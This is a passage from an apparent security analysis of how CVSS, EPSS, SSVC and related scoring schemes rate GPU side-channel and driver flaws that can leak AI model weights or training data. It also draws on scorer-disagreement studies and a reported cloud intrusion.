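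AMD scored another breach of the same boundary far higher. CVE-2024-36323 could give one virtual machine unrestricted read and write access to another's data through the GPU's image-decoding hardware. AMD rated all six impacts high, and the score was 8.8 even though the attack depends on particular conditions.

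## Does CVSS understate the loss of model or training data?

CVSS can understate a company's loss when an attacker steals a private model, and it has almost no way to count harm to the people whose records were used to train it. It doesn't consistently understate the severity of GPU side channels, because many of them have leaked little outside a laboratory. Any error is hard to measure because experienced scorers often give the same flaw different scores.

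### What the data is worth

A flaw's CVSS base score doesn't depend on what data its users keep on their GPUs. LeftoverLocals scores 6.5 under CVSS 3.1 whether the affected company's main asset is a private model or it only uses its GPU to run a display.

FIRST replies in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) places monetary losses, damage to reputation and the number of customers affected outside the system. The vendor that scores a driver flaw can't know these things about each customer. FIRST accepts in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that base scores alone give little information about the impact on a particular organisation. Customers are supposed to add that information through the environmental score.

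This is a good defence of the design, but many organisations use the base score for decisions it wasn't meant to settle. According to FIRST's *User Guide* for CVSS version 3.1 (2019), the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS. It found that 59% used CVSS to decide what to fix first, but only 55% used either the temporal or the environmental score, which are optional, at work. NVIDIA publishes only base scores, so its customers have to work out the other two themselves.

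Cloud customers know what their models are worth, but the provider usually decides when to install a new driver. A provider with hundreds of customers may know no more about the value of their models than NVIDIA does.

Customers can also set the confidentiality requirement too low by following FIRST's advice. The 2019 guide recommends High for an organisation's most sensitive data, but allows Medium if the owner encrypts that data in storage. A company that encrypts its weights on disk could therefore choose Medium and leave the LeftoverLocals score at 6.5, when High would raise it to 8.6. Disk encryption doesn't protect against this attack, because the GPU normally has to work on decrypted weights.

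Version 4.0 partly solves this problem because its confidentiality requirement defaults to High, which rates the data as very valuable. The criticism that CVSS ignores the data's value applies most strongly to version 3.1, which NVIDIA's policy page still lists.

### Leaks that add up

CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 both rate lost confidentiality as None, Low or High. Many side channels reveal a secret slowly, in part, or only with some probability, so it isn't obvious which rating fits.

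Suppose an attacker wants to learn one bit of a weight, and each timing measurement points to the right value 51% of the time. A single measurement is barely better than a coin toss. The attacker can take *n* measurements and go with the majority. On average, right answers will outnumber wrong ones by 0.02*n*, and if the errors are independent, chance will shift that lead by about √*n*. The lead is therefore

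0.02*n* ÷ √*n* = 0.02√*n*

standard deviations. With 10,000 measurements, that is two standard deviations, and the attacker gets the bit right about 98% of the time. With 62,500, it is five, and the attacker is wrong about once in 3.5 million bits.

The LoRA add-on described earlier had 32,768 weights for one table. At 16 bits each, that makes 524,288 bits, so at 62,500 measurements per bit the attacker would probably get every one right. The whole job would take

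524,288 × 62,500 ≈ 33 billion measurements,

or about nine hours at a million measurements a second. At a thousand a second, it would take more than a year.

A single measurement would justify rating the loss as Low at most, but the whole attack could justify High. The rules favour scoring the whole attack. FIRST tells scorers to rate the final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, and in version 4.0, attack complexity doesn't depend on how long an attack takes or how many attempts it needs. It is therefore too strong to say that CVSS can't handle slow leaks.

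The wording could still mislead a scorer. FIRST's definition of a High loss of availability covers repeated attacks that each do a little damage and eventually stop a service. Its definition of a High loss of confidentiality has no equivalent sentence, though FIRST could easily add one.

CVSS also doesn't measure how fast an attack is, so the nine-hour attack and the year-long one could receive the same score. Real noise may make the attack harder. If a chip's temperature drifts or another program interferes in a regular way, the errors aren't independent and more measurements may not help. Even with two million recordings, Horvath and colleagues couldn't reliably find a single weight of a language model.

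Some leaks never reveal a whole secret. Membership inference, for example, tells the attacker only whether a record was probably in the training data, so a confidentiality impact of Low fits. High fits if revealing that would do serious harm, as it might for a patient whose record was in a cancer dataset.

Adding a Medium confidentiality rating would narrow the gap between Low and High. If its constant were 0.39, midway between theirs, a leak with LeftoverLocals' other ratings would score 5.2 under version 3.1, compared with 3.8 for Low and 6.5 for High. But scorers could then disagree about where Low ends and where High begins, instead of about a single boundary between them.

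### A stolen password can outrank a stolen model

An administrator can make a stolen password useless within minutes by changing it, but the owner of a stolen model has no similar remedy. The thief can keep running the model on other hardware, even after the owner patches the GPU or trains a replacement.

No metric that affects the score reflects this difference. Version 4.0 has a supplemental metric called Recovery, but it describes how well a system can restore its services after an attack, and someone may copy a model without interrupting the server.

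In a worked example in FIRST's 2019 guide, a flaw that lets a local attacker with an ordinary account obtain the administrator's password scores 7.8. If the same attacker instead obtained a complete private model and the scope was unchanged, the flaw would score 5.5. The password flaw scores 2.3 points higher, even though the owner can change a password but can't undo the loss of a model.

The guide's reason is that the attacker can log in with the password and then read, change or delete anything on the machine. This makes sense, because an attacker with that access could probably steal the model too. But when a remote attacker gets a password and may have nowhere to use it, the guide counts only the loss of confidentiality, and the score is 7.5.

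Leaks of medical records and source code are as permanent as leaks of model weights. A model may even lose value faster than either, since its owner can train a better one, while a diagnosis in a training record stays sensitive for the patient's whole life. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to change how CVSS treats many kinds of data, and it doesn't obviously justify a special rule for weights.

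### A timing flaw that leaked keys

Cryptographic keys are the closest comparison to model weights, because attackers can target both through side channels. In August 2026, AMD disclosed CVE-2026-43606, a timing flaw in the digital signature code of its Vitis libraries, which developers use to program AMD's reprogrammable chips. According to AMD's *Vitis™ Vulnerabilities*, an attacker with local access might work out the private key from the code's timing or electromagnetic emissions.

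AMD rated the loss of both confidentiality and integrity as High and printed a score of 7.7. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43606* (2026) gives the same score in its copy of the record. But NVD's *CVE-2026-43606 Detail* (2026) shows 8.5 for AMD's own version 4.0 vector. The likeliest explanation is that AMD put a version 3.1 score beside a version 4.0 vector. The equivalent ratings, with scope unchanged, give the following result in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*:

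(8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85) + 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 7.69,

which rounds up to 7.7. On either figure the flaw is rated High, a level that LeftoverLocals doesn't reach under either version. Most of the difference comes from the integrity rating.

| Harm that the scorer rates High | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and integrity | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Confidentiality only | 6.2 | 6.9 |

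The integrity rating is reasonable for a signing key, because someone who steals the key can forge the owner's signature, and others can then no longer trust it. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists another timing flaw, CVE-2026-6727, at 8.3, even though the attacker needs elevated privileges. That attacker could also falsify keys that a computer uses to prove its identity or condition.

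Stolen weights don't let an attacker forge anything in this way, but they could help the attacker design inputs that fool the original model, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did using substitutes for two vision models. A scorer might count this as a low loss of integrity, which would raise LeftoverLocals from 6.5 to 7.3 under version 3.1. But FIRST defines loss of integrity mainly as unauthorised changes to data, and an altered input image changes nothing inside the victim's system.

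Size is another reason for the difference in ratings. The signing key in AMD's library has 256 bits, so a successful attack can recover all of it. No published side-channel attack has recovered the weights of a full-size language model from a GPU. An attack that did so would remove this reason for a lower rating.

The remaining reasons have more to do with convention than harm. People expect cryptographic code to protect its keys against timing attacks, so AMD could treat the leak as a mistake in its own library. AMD released a corrected version on 23 June, seven weeks before the bulletin. GPU vendors have made no comparable promise about model weights. FIRST's examples of a High loss also include private keys but not weights.

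AMD also rated CVE-2026-43606 as having no special attack requirements, although timing attacks often need many measurements under suitable conditions. A scorer who rated a GPU timing channel the same way would give it a higher score than the estimates in the previous section.

### People whose records trained the model

A leak can harm someone who has never used the GPU or heard of the company that owns it. If an attacker learns that a patient's record was in a hospital's training set, the patient may suffer more than the hospital. But the vendor's connection to the patient is indirect, because it sells the chip to the hospital or its cloud provider.

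CVSS scores harm to systems. In version 4.0, a loss of confidentiality is Low if it causes no direct, serious loss to the vulnerable system, and the definition doesn't mention people described in the data. In an example about a crashed web server, the 2019 guide states that "users are not considered components".

Version 4.0 counts some harm to people through a value called Safety, which a customer can use to raise the score. Safety covers predictable physical injuries that are at least major. It applies only to a loss of integrity or availability, so it doesn't cover harm from a leak, such as losing a job because of a leaked diagnosis.

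Before FIRST added Safety to CVSS, *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) criticised the system's lack of attention to human life. Wunder and colleagues summarise a 2021 critique, probably this one, that used flaws in medical devices as an example. Safety addresses the criticism for a device that could injure a patient, but not for one that could expose the patient's records.

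The confidentiality requirement is a partial answer, because FIRST counts harm to individuals associated with an organisation, such as its employees and customers. A hospital could therefore set the requirement to High because of the harm to its patients. It's much less clear that a person is "associated" with a developer that copied their posts from the internet.

FIRST's 2019 guide mentions a proposal to combine existing metrics into a privacy score. It also lets industries publish extensions with their own scores if they leave the standard metrics unchanged. No GPU vendor appears to use such an extension.

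A vendor can reasonably answer that it doesn't know whether a customer's GPU is processing hospital records or weather data, and that privacy law covers that difference. The evidence of harm from side channels is also limited, because the best membership test on an accelerator used a model the researchers had built. Residual-memory leaks are more worrying because a training job has to load its records into memory, where a leak could expose them without the attacker having to infer anything.

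### Shared and dedicated servers

Co-residency is routine on a shared server and rare on a dedicated one, but the base score assumes it in both cases.

This assumption can make the score too high for someone who never shares a GPU, but not too low for someone who does. The owner of a dedicated server can correct the error with an environmental score. FIRST also lets vendors publish different base scores for different products or platforms, so AMD could publish one for its consumer cards and another for its data-centre accelerators. A vendor that publishes only one score must use the highest.

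The 2019 guide makes an exception for unreasonable configurations, such as one that the vendor explicitly says customers should never use. A vendor would have a weak case for applying this exception to strangers who share a GPU under Multi-Process Service. Microsoft says the service provides only minimal isolation, but that warning doesn't tell customers never to use it.

CVSS does leave out how many victims an attacker can reach, and the base score is the same whether the attacker wants a particular company's data or anyone's. Suppose a cloud provider assigns customers at random to 1,000 shared GPUs. An attacker who rents time on one of them has a 0.1% chance of sharing it with a particular company, and would need about 700 tries for a 50% chance. An attacker who wants anyone's data may succeed on the first try, and could then move to another GPU.

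### When a High rating overstates the harm

Many side-channel papers, including several described earlier, test attacks on a machine with little other activity, against a known model and with plenty of time to prepare. On a production system, the signal may be too weak to exploit, as Song and colleagues found. Rating these leaks High because the same method might one day recover a whole model would overstate the experimental results.

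*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga, Geimer and Maurice, 2026) warns more broadly that results from a controlled laboratory can't be meaningfully compared with results from a realistic setting such as a cloud. It reviews 83 papers from eight leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 on side channels that arise from a processor's internal design. It checks for 19 flaws in how researchers tested their attacks, such as using only a simplified environment or not measuring the effect of noise, and finds an average of 5.72 flaws per paper.

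The attacks may still work outside the laboratory. Some of the 19 flaws, such as unpublished code or an unnamed processor model, make a result harder to check but don't inflate it. The review also predates most of the GPU attacks published in 2025 and 2026. It is a stronger reason to describe carefully what an attack can achieve than to give it a low score.

The base score assumes a well-informed attacker, a vulnerable configuration and working attack code, although FIRST says only three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits. If a scorer also rates a doubtful loss as High, the score combines several worst cases that may rarely occur together.

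Customers can lower a CVSS 4.0 score when nobody has reported an attack. A side-channel attack may leave no evidence, so a lack of reports is less reassuring than it would be for a flaw that crashes machines.

Overrating a side channel can also delay more urgent fixes. An administrator who has to fix every flaw scored above 4.0 might spend a week on a timing channel that reveals the length of answers, while a driver bug that gives an attacker control of the machine goes unpatched.

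On the other hand, attacks improve. Horvath and colleagues, for instance, needed far fewer recordings than an earlier attack of the same type. The base score is supposed to stay constant over time, but a scorer's confidence in what an attacker can achieve depends on the attacks known so far. A Low rating that is fair today may need to change if a new paper demonstrates a stronger attack.

### How far scorers disagree

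Wunder and colleagues ran the most detailed study of whether people apply CVSS consistently. They first interviewed three experts and surveyed another 18 to find the metrics that caused the most trouble. In the main survey, in the winter of 2020–21, 196 participants each scored four flaws in ordinary software under version 3.1. They had used CVSS for an average of six and a half years.

Scope produced the least agreement. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers tested it, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed", whichever was correct. Two participants picked at random would therefore agree only

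0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time, about as often as two coin tosses. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, the results ranged from 0.04 to 0.08. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For LeftoverLocals, the choice of scope changes the score by a full point.

Participants also disagreed on other metrics. About 70% classed an attack on the Chrome browser as coming over the network, while 30% called it local. More years of experience with CVSS didn't make people more accurate, but consulting FIRST's documents did. About 30% had never read those documents, and the median assessment took five minutes.

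Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed level. Participants raised the severity 27 times and lowered it 24 times, which looks like inconsistency rather than a tendency to score too low.

The study is limited as evidence about GPU leaks because it included no side channels and didn't test agreement on confidentiality, the metric with the largest effect on a leak's score. The researchers left out all three impact metrics, including confidentiality, because these metrics depend heavily on context. In the main survey, participants made 67 comments about lacking the context to rate impact, compared with nine for scope. This suggests that people may disagree even more about confidentiality, but nobody has measured that disagreement for leaks of model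 data.

Two earlier studies, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, also found disagreement. In 2015, Holm and Afridi found that 38% of the version 2 ratings from 384 participants had a different severity level from NVD's. In 2020, Allodi and colleagues tested version 3.0 with 73 participants but left out scope, because even CVSS's designers had trouble judging it. Version 4.0 has since replaced scope with separate ratings for each affected system, but neither these studies nor the 2023 one tested whether that helps.

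Wunder and colleagues also asked about weaknesses that help an attacker but do no damage by themselves. When the weakness was a web server revealing its software version, only 9% of participants gave it a severity of None, and most rated it Medium. One participant, scoring a weakness of this kind, chose "physical" access to get the low score that seemed right. A vendor scoring a faint timing channel could also work backwards from a desired score, although there is no evidence that GPU vendors do.

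Most of those surveyed still found CVSS useful, partly because customers and suppliers recognise it. They were probably right that a shared rough measure is better than none. But a one-point difference between the scores of two GPU leaks is too small to show which is worse, unless the reader also checks the ratings behind the scores.

### What the formula rests on

According to Wunder and colleagues, Spring and others wrote in 2018 that the CVSS formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified" and that companies misuse the base score as a measure of risk. The ratings High, Low and None rank losses without measuring how much worse one is than another, but the formula assigns each rating an exact number. In version 3.1, those numbers make a High loss of confidentiality about two and a half times as bad as a Low one when scope is unchanged.

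FIRST fit these constants to experts' severity judgments, which are evidence of what the experts thought rather than of how much damage the flaws did. If those experts gave little thought to stolen AI models, the formula would have the same gap. The table in version 4.0 has this weakness too, because it also comes from expert comparisons.

Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, partly defend the version 3 formula by pointing out that it resembles a probability calculation. Multiplying the access ratings is like finding the chance that an attacker gets past several independent obstacles, and the impact calculation is like finding the chance that at least one of several kinds of harm occurs. This resemblance makes the formula's structure intuitive, but it doesn't explain why the constant for a High loss should be 0.56 rather than, say, 0.7.

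Changing the constants would do little to settle the argument about GPU leaks. A larger constant for High would raise the score of every flaw with a High loss, including those that leak passwords and customer lists. It wouldn't help a scorer decide whether half a model, or a reliable guess about a training record, counts as High.

### Few studies cover hardware

Hardly anyone has studied how well CVSS scores hardware side channels, and there appears to be no study of how scorers rate leaks from AI accelerators.

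Hepp and colleagues developed CRESS, a system for scoring attacks that involve taking a chip apart or reconstructing its design, and interviewed specialists to decide how much each factor should count. CRESS separates information stored on a device, such as user data and keys, from intellectual property, such as the chip's design, while CVSS has one confidentiality rating for both. A similar distinction could help with AI, because a user's prompt and a company's model weights are both confidential, but exposing them harms different people.

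The researchers conclude that CRESS is much more expressive than CVSS for these attacks. They tested it on six case studies they chose themselves, so other scorers might find a smaller advantage. None of the cases they describe involves stealing a model from a GPU.

*A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Defenses in Cryptography* (2021) found that published CVSS version 2 scores for side channels in cryptographic software were lower than those for other types of flaw, because the attacks were harder to carry out and seemed to do less damage. The survey describes the loss of keys or messages as a partial breach of confidentiality and notes that CVSS has no criteria specific to these attacks.

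AMD's High ratings for CVE-2026-43606 show that scorers can now treat a leaked key as a serious loss. FIRST's later definitions probably made this easier by naming private keys. Adding a complete private model to FIRST's examples could also make High ratings for stolen weights easier to justify, but FIRST would still have to say how much of a model an attacker must recover for a High rating.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) is slightly less relevant here because it considers CVSS for attacks on language models themselves, such as inputs designed to make them misbehave. Those attacks go through the model's normal inputs, whereas a GPU side channel can leak data from a model that is behaving as its owner intended.

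## How else could operators decide what to fix first?

Operators can also rank flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, but this works much better for driver bugs than for side channels. Forecasts of exploitation and lists of exploited flaws depend on someone noticing attacks, and theft through a side channel would probably go unnoticed. A decision tree called SSVC helps a little more because it takes into account how much depends on the affected machine. Metrics that describe the leak itself, such as the number of measurements needed to recover a secret, work best for side channels, but vendors' bulletins seldom include them.

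### A longer queue

NVIDIA has been disclosing driver flaws in larger batches. An unofficial copy of NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October 2025 lists six. The bulletin of May 2026 covered 14, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, and the releases of 30 September covered 114. Three dates are too few to establish a trend, and a larger batch may only mean people are searching harder for flaws.

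NVIDIA rated at least one vGPU software flaw in the September releases Critical. Security NEXT attributes the display driver flaws mostly to memory errors, along with integer overflows and faulty access checks, and doesn't mention side channels.

One driver update normally fixes many of the 114 flaws together, so an administrator mainly has to decide how soon to install it and on which machines first. In May, OSG (2026) told its members that the Linux display driver flaws seemed the most relevant to them among those fixed in a set of updates that also covered two NVIDIA packages for running AI models.

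Side channels fit badly into this routine because the fix is often a setting, an optional mode or a change to where customers' jobs run. Such a fix doesn't arrive with the next update, so someone has to decide on it separately.

A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, shows that a severity score may not be enough to decide whether to patch, even for an ordinary bug. The poster, who managed GPU servers on a financial firm's closed network, asked whether a use-after-free that NVIDIA had scored 8.8 needed patching, since it could only be exploited locally. A closed network keeps outsiders away, but an employee could still run the attack, or someone could copy in a malicious file with a new model.

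The servers ran five different driver versions. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* gives 580.159.03 as the cutoff for one driver branch, so the servers on 580.65.06 needed the update and those on 580.173.02 didn't. Another server ran 575.57.08. OSG's list of affected branches doesn't include 575, but the branch may be missing because NVIDIA no longer maintains it, not because it is safe.

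### The intrusion at NHN Cloud

Attackers do use GPU driver bugs. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, announced on 6 December 2026 that intruders had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's drivers and installed malware. The first known attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, according to 新浪网's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026), which carries a Chinese state television report on the company's notice.

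The intruders breached containers, and NHN Cloud later found malicious code on some hypervisors. Some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had also communicated with outside addresses. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out that NHN Cloud hasn't explained how the intruders got from the containers to the hypervisors. A driver bug alone could have been enough, because containers share the host's driver. But NHN Cloud also disabled the interface to a compromised management tool and revoked privileges that it believed had leaked, so the intruders may have used the tool and those privileges as well.

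NHN Cloud hasn't named the flaws the intruders used. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) lists five High-rated flaws from NVIDIA's September bulletin, but says nobody has confirmed that the intruders used any of them. If they did, the fix had already been available to NHN Cloud for 60 days. They may instead have used an older flaw, or one that NVIDIA hadn't yet fixed.

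NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data when it announced the intrusion. Two days later NHN Payco, a payment service, said a cyberattack had exposed the personal information of about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. The data included some resident registration numbers and photographs of identity documents, according to The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026). Payco said it had encrypted the important information and that the attackers hadn't obtained the decryption keys. *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* (차, 2026) attributes Payco's leak to the breach at NHN Cloud.

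### Would anyone notice a side-channel theft?

No public report appears to describe criminals using LeftoverLocals or a GPU side channel such as Pixnapping, the attack that stole login codes from Android screens.

The absence of reports is weak evidence that attacks haven't happened. NHN Cloud's intruders left malware behind, and the company published two outside addresses that customers could look for in their logs. But an attacker who times memory accesses on a rented GPU installs nothing on the victim's machine and sends no traffic from it, so the victim's logs contain nothing to search for. The provider sees a paying customer running a program that reads its own memory.

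A company could still discover a theft later, for example by recognising its model in a rival's product. But it would have trouble proving that a side channel was the cause, because a stolen password or a careless employee would also explain the loss.

Attackers may also have little reason to use side channels. An intruder who controls a hypervisor can usually read customers' memory directly, which is far more useful than estimating the length of an answer. Most operators give side channels low priority, which may therefore be right in many cases, but nobody can confirm that by counting known attacks.

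### Predicting exploitation with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will be seen exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also owns CVSS, publishes new estimates every day using a statistical model trained on past attacks. Its inputs include the type of product and whether attack code is public.

LeftoverLocals had an EPSS score of 1.18% on 15 June 2026, down from 2.06%, according to Exploit Intel. If the model is well calibrated, attacks will be observed on about 12 of every 1,000 flaws with that score within a month. CIRCL's *CVE-2022-23826* (2026) gives a score of 0.016% for a bug in AMD's graphics interface that lets an attacker interfere after a check but before the operation that relies on it. LeftoverLocals scores about 74 times as high, probably because it has public attack code and attracted much more attention.

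EPSS doesn't automatically put a leak behind every driver bug, then. Its weakness is that it learns only from attacks that somebody detected. Suppose attackers use a driver bug and a timing channel equally often, each with a 2% chance in a given month. If defenders detect half of the driver attacks but only one in a thousand of the timing attacks, the chances of an observed attack are

0.02 × 0.5 = 1% and 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.002%.

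A perfectly accurate forecast of observed attacks would rate the driver bug 500 times as high. More data wouldn't correct this, because the timing attacks would be missing from the new data too.

Exploit Intel's page also shows how hard these forecasts are to use. It lists the 1.18% estimate beside a "High Exploit Risk" score of 62.3 out of 100 for LeftoverLocals. Exploit Intel bases that score, and its advice to prioritise patching, on one public exploit reference. The maintainers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, seem less concerned. Across 12 entries for the affected firmware package, they had deferred the flaw in seven, ignored it in four and not yet assessed it in one. Some of those entries are for old releases, so "ignored" may only mean that support had ended.

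### CISA's list of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. A flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy to get on the list. US civilian agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, and many companies use the list to set their own priorities.

CISA's list is easy to act on because an entry means that attackers have already used the flaw. It includes bugs in the drivers for Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs. LeftoverLocals has a CVE and, for many products, a remedy, but CISA has no evidence of an attack that would justify adding it. The AMD graphics bug is in the same position. Most GPU timing channels couldn't qualify even after a proven attack, because they have no CVE.

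CISA also can't list the NVIDIA driver flaw that attackers exploited in the NHN Cloud case, because NHN Cloud hasn't identified it. Until someone does, other operators can't tell which of NVIDIA's flaws has become urgent. The safest response is to treat the whole September update as urgent on any machine where strangers can run code.

### SSVC, a decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives an action instead of a number. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT/CC is based, developed it with CISA, which has its own version of the tree. CISA's version asks four things about a flaw:

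- Has anyone exploited it? The answer is none, public proof of concept, or active.
- Can an attacker automate the attack, from finding a target to exploiting it? The answer is yes or no.
- How much does a successful attack give the attacker? "Total" means full control of the software or disclosure of everything on the system. "Partial" means anything less.
- How much depends on the affected system? The answer is low, medium or high, based on its importance to the organisation's mission and the possible harm to the public.

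The tree leads to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track closely" (CISA's "Track*") adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. The table shows the branch for attacks that can't be automated, which include most attacks that need an account on a shared GPU.

| Exploitation | Technical impact | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
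|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
| None | Total | Track | Track | Track closely |
| Proof of concept | Partial | Track | Track | Track closely |
| Proof of concept | Total | Track | Track closely | Attend |
| Active | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | Total | Track | Attend | Act |

CISA published its answers to the first three questions for the AMD graphics bug on the day AMD disclosed it: no exploitation, not automatable and partial impact. The decision is therefore Track for every operator.

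LeftoverLocals has public attack code, but its impact is partial because an attacker gets only what passes through local memory. Most operators would again reach Track. A company that depends on a private model would rate the stakes as high and reach Track closely. The use-after-free from May, CVE-2026-24187, could give an attacker full control, so the same company would also reach Track closely for that flaw if nobody has exploited it. The two flaws' CVSS 3.1 scores differ by 2.3 points.

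The driver bug and LeftoverLocals get the same rating until somebody reports an attack. The driver bug then moves to Act, while LeftoverLocals moves only to Attend. An undetected attack changes neither rating, so the first question in the tree has the same limitation as EPSS.

SSVC has one clear advantage over CVSS when training data leaks. CISA's guidance on public harm covers widespread financial loss and psychological harm, so a hospital could count the effect on patients whose records leaked. A leak about one patient probably wouldn't qualify, since the guidance is about harm to many people.

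Another version of the tree, for organisations that run the affected systems, includes a question about how exposed each system is. That question would have helped the writer on NVIDIA's forum. Servers on a closed network have little exposure, which normally allows a slower schedule, but the answer would change if many people could submit jobs to them.

### Scoring systems for AI

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project of the software security nonprofit OWASP, is mainly for AI agents. In a 2025 draft, scorers give 0, 0.5 or 1 point to each of ten properties of the agent, including its autonomy, access to tools and use of memory. They average the total with the CVSS base score, then adjust the result slightly for known attacks.

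If no agent runs on the GPU, all ten properties are zero. LeftoverLocals, which scores 6.8 under CVSS 4.0, would then come to

(6.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.4.

A driver bug that scores 8.5 would come to 4.25. If the same GPU ran an agent with 7 points, the leak would come to 6.9 and the driver bug to 7.75. The driver bug scores higher in both cases because every flaw on a given server gets the same addition. The draft could help an operator decide which server to protect first, but not whether a leak on that server matters more than another bug.

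The project's name could therefore mislead someone looking for a way to value stolen weights. None of the ten properties measures how much of a model an attacker obtained or what the model was worth.

### Fewer second opinions from the US database

Operators who stay with CVSS now depend more on vendors' own scores. In April 2026, NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that submitted a flaw had already provided one. It also prioritised flaws on CISA's exploited list and those in software that the federal government uses or considers critical. NIST had faced an NVD backlog since 2024 and could hardly have kept analysing every flaw in detail.

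CIRCL's copy of the record for the AMD graphics bug gives some idea of the result. It includes an EPSS estimate from 14 June 2026, a month after AMD disclosed the bug, but still lists the NVD's status as "Awaiting Analysis". The only CVSS score is AMD's, at 1.8. This is one entry, and the NVD might have left it waiting under the old policy too.

The change matters most for leaks, because their scores depend heavily on the vendor's rating of confidentiality. NVD analysts who disagreed used to publish a different rating beside the vendor's. Without that second rating, a vendor's Low rating is more likely to go unchallenged.

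CISA fills part of the gap by adding its own information to CVE records. Exploit Intel's entry for LeftoverLocals includes a second score, 6.5, under CISA's identifier. For the AMD graphics bug, however, CISA added only its SSVC answers.

Commercial databases also publish ratings, but these can differ greatly from the vendor's. NVIDIA rated most of the May flaws High, and the UAE Cyber Security Council repeated NVIDIA's score of 8.8 for CVE-2026-24187. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 flaws instead of 14 and rates them all Low.

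Part of the difference may come from how the company scores flaws with no reported attacks. Its CVSS 4.0 vector for CVE-2026-24198, the driver bug that can expose sensitive memory, marks exploitation as unreported, which lowers the score. The vector also lists no special conditions for the attack, even though the attacker has to win a race condition. A second score is useful to operators only if the scorer has examined the flaw carefully.

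### Measuring the leak itself

Researchers can describe a side channel better than a High or Low rating does by measuring how fast it leaks information, how much each observation reveals, and how many observations an attacker needs.

#### Bits per second

The simplest measure is how fast a channel leaks data. A channel could be fast enough to seriously threaten login codes but too slow to threaten a model. If Pixnapping reveals one bit with each pixel, its faster rate is about two bits per second. A six-digit login code contains about 20 bits, so stealing one would take about 10 seconds. Stealing a billion-weight model, at 16 billion bits, would take about 250 years.

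Speed figures often come from covert channels, such as the one Han and Talbot set up between two cooperating programs. Sending a billion-weight model over that channel at its top speed of 44 million bits per second would take about six minutes, but a real victim doesn't help the attacker by sending its weights in a convenient code. Such figures are therefore better treated as a sign of how clear the channel is than as a prediction of how fast a secret will leak.

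#### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much an observation reduces the attacker's uncertainty about a secret. If *X* is the secret and *Y* is what the attacker observes,

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty in bits before the observation, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit if the observation fully reveals the result and zero if it reveals nothing.

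A vendor could truthfully publish very different leakage figures for the same attack, depending on the attacker's starting knowledge, so that knowledge has to be part of the figure. The attack on Intel's AMX unit flagged 78% of training records and 16% of other records. Each result gives the attacker about 0.30 bits in a test where half the records come from the training set, but about 0.013 bits if only one record in a hundred does.

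An average can also hide how leakage is distributed across weights. Suppose one channel reveals a single bit of every 16-bit weight, and another reveals one weight in sixteen completely and nothing about the others. Both leak one bit per weight on average, but the first leaves 32,768 possible values for each weight, while the second gives the attacker the exact values of about 6% of the weights.

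For a password or a word in a prompt, a more useful question may be how much the attacker's best guess improves. An attacker who has to pick one of 1,000 equally likely words starts with a 0.1% chance. Xu and colleagues, who timed a cache on Apple's M1, picked the right word more than 90% of the time when they could use the GPU. For a list of 1,000 words, a 90% success rate is a 900-fold improvement, or

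log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits,

out of just under 10. That figure is easier to connect to harm than an average over all guesses.

#### Measurements needed

Engineers who protect smart cards and other cryptographic devices often count the measurements an attacker needs to recover a key. Operators can also count the measurements needed to recover a model's weights. This count shows how much Horvath and colleagues improved on BarraCUDA, the earlier attack of the same type.

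The count also shows what a mitigation achieves. In the earlier example of reading weights bit by bit, the number of measurements needed, *n*, depends on *ε*, the amount by which a single measurement's accuracy exceeds 50%:

*n* ∝ 1 ÷ *ε*².

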